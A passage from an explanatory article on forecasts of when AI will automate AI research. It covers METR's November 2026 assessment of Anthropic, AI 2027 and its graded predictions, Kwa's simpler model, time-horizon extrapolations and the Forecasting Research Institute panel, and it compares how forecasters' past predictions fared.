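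Even if it passes the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues expect it could produce a growth spurt and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Repeatedly halving the compute that process uses brings the total from 100 units down to 75, 62.5 and about 56, but never below 50. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips are 50% efficient, AI can make them at most twice as efficient.

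Any acceleration may also be confined to checkable tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all abilities.

### What the November evidence changed

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled gave people a reason to revise their views. Davidson moved strongly towards the view that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately towards the view that progress will keep accelerating once it does.

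He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

| Stage | What it depends on | How his view changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better models supply more research labour | How good they are at AI research | Much stronger than he thought |
| More labour produces more research effort | Whether chips hold the work back | Stronger, but compute bottlenecks are still plausible |
| More effort produces better models | How hard further progress is | A little stronger |

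The stages multiply, like the terms in Cunningham's condition. With the numbers from the first example, the product of 1, 0.5 and 1.2 is 0.6, so progress would fizzle out. But better software also makes models more capable, so doubling efficiency might more than double the labour. If it quadrupled the labour, the first number would be 2 and the product 1.2, and progress would accelerate even with fixed chips. This is why Davidson's change of mind about the first stage matters. A moderate rise in capability had recently led to a large increase in the research labour that AI supplied.

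The timelines depend on how good AI already is at research and how fast it is improving, and the report contained direct evidence on both. An explosion depends on what happens later, when labour has grown far more than compute. Even if Anthropic doubled its pace without extra chips for experiments, as Davidson assumes, compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible than an early one. With a σ below 1, research effort rises noticeably at first and then flattens, so the early rise can look a lot like the start of an explosion.

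He is also cautious because of methods that depend on scale. He counts METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks as some evidence against that worry, but the doubling happened while training compute was growing, so it can't show what would happen if that growth stopped.

The argument keeps some force even if AI didn't cause the speed-up. Davidson points out that if research effort didn't rise much, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third stage instead. I find this less convincing as evidence for compounding, because a new method such as RL can make progress easier for a year or two without making the step after that easier.

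Davidson thinks the evidence favours acceleration but that it "still could go either way". He also thinks the answer matters less than people assume, because full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and he doesn't believe society could cope with that pace either.

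## Reading the forecasts and checking them against the record

Despite the doubt about compounding, several forecasters have predicted dates for the automation of AI research, mostly between early 2027 and 2032. A panel forecasting a much broader milestone chose dates around 2050. Comparing these forecasts requires knowing which trend each one extends, which milestone it covers, what it assumes about compounding, and what result would count against it.

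Extending a trend can go badly wrong. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives the example of Anthropic's revenue, which had recently grown at a rate that would multiply it by 85 in a year. If that rate continued, Anthropic's revenue would match the present output of the world economy in early 2028. Its growth will obviously slow before then. Time horizons have no such obvious limit, so it is harder to tell when someone has extended them too far.

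### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Its *Timelines Forecast* dates the first milestone, a superhuman coder, in two ways. One method extends METR's time-horizon trend. The other estimates when models will max out RE-Bench, METR's early set of research engineering tasks, and then adds time for the gap between a benchmark and real work at a leading company. In the scenario, progress starts to compound after this milestone, when superhuman coders speed up the research that leads to superintelligence.

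According to *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely single year, though many readers took it to be the team's median. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The article suggests treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed, which would mean about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as quickly.

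The scenario contained many predictions that people could check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events:

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

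They estimated that the quantitative measures were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. But that figure averages measures of very unequal relevance, and the one that matters most for self-improvement, how much AI helps researchers, was far behind. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

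Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the team's published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario came out about 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year, and dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so their range was later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

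### How one forecaster's dates moved

The group replaced its forecasting method in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's dates then came forward again:

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
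|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AI company as having an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to achieve than an Automated Coder, so his view changed less between April and August than the table suggests.

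In August the group gave most weight to how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI sped up coding by a factor of 2, and assumed that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. He also assumed that the part of the factor above 1 doubled every five months. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's speed-up. If we start in November 2026 with Kwa's estimate of 2.5, the same method still gives spring 2028. Cotra's estimate of about 10 would leave only one more doubling and bring the date forward by a year, to spring 2027. Both estimates cover researchers' work as a whole, and the coding speed-up would probably be higher.

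### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They took the assessment to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a figure that can be reached by dividing METR's estimate of 2 by 1.2, the pace without AI's help. A speedup of 1.7 would put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

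They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
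| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace or Anthropic's own data. METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, and if it is too high, several of the dates will be too early.

Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The mismatch is evidence against the model, but also a reason to doubt the measurement. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's assumptions and selected the runs that matched the new figure, so the February date depends on runs that had seemed very unlikely. They looked for the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

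When they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. An increase from 1.2 to 1.7 means the excess over 1 more than tripled in six months. If a similar assessment in May 2027 still gave about 1.7, that result would count strongly against the earliest dates.

### METR's simpler model

In February 2026 Kwa built a model with far fewer moving parts. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and a single one of them, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters and leaves out time horizons altogether. It extends the growth of effective compute and assumes that the share of research tasks AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve:

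f = σ(v × ln(effective compute ÷ E))

Here f is the share of tasks that AI has automated, E is the effective compute at which half the tasks are automated, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. People do all the remaining tasks, so by Amdahl's law they finish the work 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

Kwa thought that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% would require 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The table uses a factor of about 20.

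| Effective compute | Share automated | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 20 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 400 | 88% | 8.4 |
| 8,000 | 95% | 21 |
| 160,000 | 98% | 56 |
| 3.3 million | 99.3% | 149 |

Kwa estimated that at the start of 2026, methods were improving fivefold a year and training compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, moving down one row takes 14 months, and moving from the top row to the bottom takes almost six years. In the full model, AI's help speeds this up, while slower growth in chips after 2029 slows it down.

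Kwa's model allows gains to feed back into research, but its assumptions are deliberately conservative: AI never automates the last few tasks, and extra work on the automated ones can't make up for slow progress on the rest. It still predicts 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people slow it down. His own model gave a later date only when he assumed both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns.

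METR says the model probably can't be tested against data from before 2026, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. But it can be checked against later measurements. With inputs from the middle of Kwa's ranges, the model gives a labour speed-up of about 1.9 in July 2026 and 2.2 in October. The July figure is slightly too low if Kwa's separate estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic that month is right, and far too low if Cotra's figure of 10 is.

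Kwa also assumes a smooth curve and doesn't model research judgement separately. If models keep getting better at programming but their judgement lags, automation could stall well below 99%.

### "Within a year, if acceleration compounds"

Cotra makes the most dramatic of these forecasts. She argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. People who repeat the date often leave out the condition, even though the argument depends mostly on it.

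METR measured only one change of pace, and progress could settle at the new rate. The extrapolation would look much more credible if Anthropic's pace kept rising through the first half of 2027, and much less credible if it stayed at about twice the old pace.

### Extending a 27-hour horizon to a month

Time horizons are the easiest trend to extend by hand. In November 2026, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in the tests by Kinniment and colleagues. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times as long, so reaching it would take log₂(6.2) = 2.6 doublings. The table starts from 20 November and compares METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months with its older one of seven months.

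| Target | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success on one-month tasks | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 80% success on one-month tasks | 5.1 | May 2028 | November 2029 |
| 50% success on tasks that take an experienced insider a month | 6.0 | September 2028 | May 2030 |

The 80% row assumes that the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. The insider row uses Wiblin's rough suggestion that someone who knows the software well might finish some of METR's tasks in a tenth of the measured time.

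Switching from the faster doubling time to the slower one delays the simplest target by nine months. Requiring an 80% success rate delays it by about eight months, even at the faster pace. Two people can therefore agree on the trend and still give dates for "month-long tasks" that are months apart.

None of these dates is a forecast for automated AI research, because the trend covers tasks with checkable answers. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also suggests that long horizons could be easier to reach than they look. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a team can divide a month-long project into smaller jobs. If AI managers could divide the work and keep good records, agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't work completely, since working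 out how to split a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

### Different milestones, different beliefs

The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polled experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) in April and May 2026. It published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Respondents forecast when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

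| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superintelligence | End of 2027, as a fast scenario |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

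Part of the gap arises because the forecasts use different milestones. AI could take over research at one laboratory while still performing badly in law or management, and a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date for "every" occupation by decades. A panel member could therefore accept METR's 2032 date for AI research and still answer 2050 for every occupation.

But Lifland and colleagues also forecast a milestone much like the panel's. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their milestone is in some ways stricter than the panel's, yet their dates are around 20 years earlier. The panel answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic, which could explain some of the gap, but hardly two decades. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about what happens once AI is good at research.

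People who expect compounding tend to put the milestones close together, because they think an AI that automates its own development will soon learn the other jobs. Without compounding, each occupation may need its own data and training, so the dates need not be close. The choice of milestone therefore matters far more in a slow forecast than in a fast one.

An earlier pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute separated beliefs about AI's ability from beliefs about acceleration. It asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The two groups mostly agreed when told to assume that AI already outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, with medians of 20.5% and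 18%.

The experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. The experts put the risk of each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, above 18%, while the superforecasters put each below 0.5%. A gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters pointed to physical limits and human intervention, and better measurements of AI research would do little to settle disagreements about those.

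### Too fast in 2025

Forecasters generally overestimated progress on coding benchmarks in 2025. In an AI Digest survey, participants predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue, however, by a factor of about two. Epoch AI notes that the participants were mostly junior and had fairly short timelines, so they aren't a neutral sample of expert opinion.

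GPT-5's time horizon fell far short of the eight hours that Greenblatt had thought possible by then. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

Anthropic made an even bolder forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition included matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt explained his doubts in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The deadline is a few months away, and people will probably disagree about whether the forecast came true, because a model can exceed prizewinners at proving theorems and still choose poor experiments.

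### Too slow in 2026

After GPT-5, Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. That rate implies a horizon of about 16 hours in November 2026 if we start from GPT-5's result on METR's original tasks, or 24 hours if we start from its result on the tasks METR introduced in January. In November, METR measured 27 hours on harder tasks, so his forecast was a little too cautious.

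He also gave a 25% chance of 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028. In the table above, models don't reach that level until May 2028 even at METR's faster pace, so he may be right to doubt it.

Greenblatt's forecast of the progress speed-up did worse. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, while the AI Futures team inferred a figure of 1.7 from METR's assessment. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. But the size of Greenblatt's miss depends on how much of the speed-up is credited to AI. If AI's direct help accounts for only 44% of a doubling, as Tadepalli argues, Anthropic would have moved at 1.56 times its old pace without it. AI then sped up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.56, or about 1.3, which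 is the top of Greenblatt's range.

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 seemed to fail sooner than any other. She expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time of her forecast had a horizon of about five hours. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. By 5 March Cotra considered her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by December.

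METR's 27 hours is much closer to her January median than to her March revision. The comparison isn't quite fair because the November tasks are harder, but on the published figures, her January forecast was probably more accurate.

The METR pilot study's forecasts can't be checked until 2029. The study asked about a threefold acceleration, which is more than a doubling at one company, but the two are measured against different periods. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose much more slowly in the years before reasoning models, so progress may already be close to three times as fast as it was then. However, the study would have a panel judge models by their economic value instead of using an index.

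### What the misses have in common

The errors go in both directions, so they don't show a consistent bias toward excitement or caution. Many followed a recent surprise. Greenblatt roughly halved his probability of very short timelines after GPT-5, a few months before coding agents improved enough to change many programmers' minds. Cotra raised her estimate at least fourfold after Opus 4.6. By the time Wiblin published a video about why people's timelines were getting longer, opinion had reversed. New evidence should change a forecast, but a single model is a noisy measurement, and these forecasters may have given the latest one too much weight.

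Forecasters also had trouble estimating how much AI was already helping. The AI 2027 forecasters later decided that they had overestimated its help in early 2025, and their model then treated the acceleration that METR reported in 2026 as very unlikely. An error in estimating today's labour speed-up affects every later date in a forecast, as Kokotajlo's calculation shows, and published estimates of that speed-up still differ by a factor of four.

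Their mistakes may not be independent either. Most of these forecasters use METR's data, and they read one another's drafts. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all gave Cotra comments or other help with her November article. When several of them change their predicted dates in the same week, the changes are closer to a shared reaction to one report than to separate findings.

Most of the checkable errors concern the pace of progress, and they are usually smaller than a factor of two. That is a respectable record for such a fast-moving subject, but it covers only intermediate predictions, such as benchmark scores and revenue. It also comes mostly from people who expect rapid change, because they publish forecasts that can be checked within a year or two. People who expect slower change have had much less chance to be wrong, because a forecast of 2050 includes few predictions that can be checked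 by 2026.
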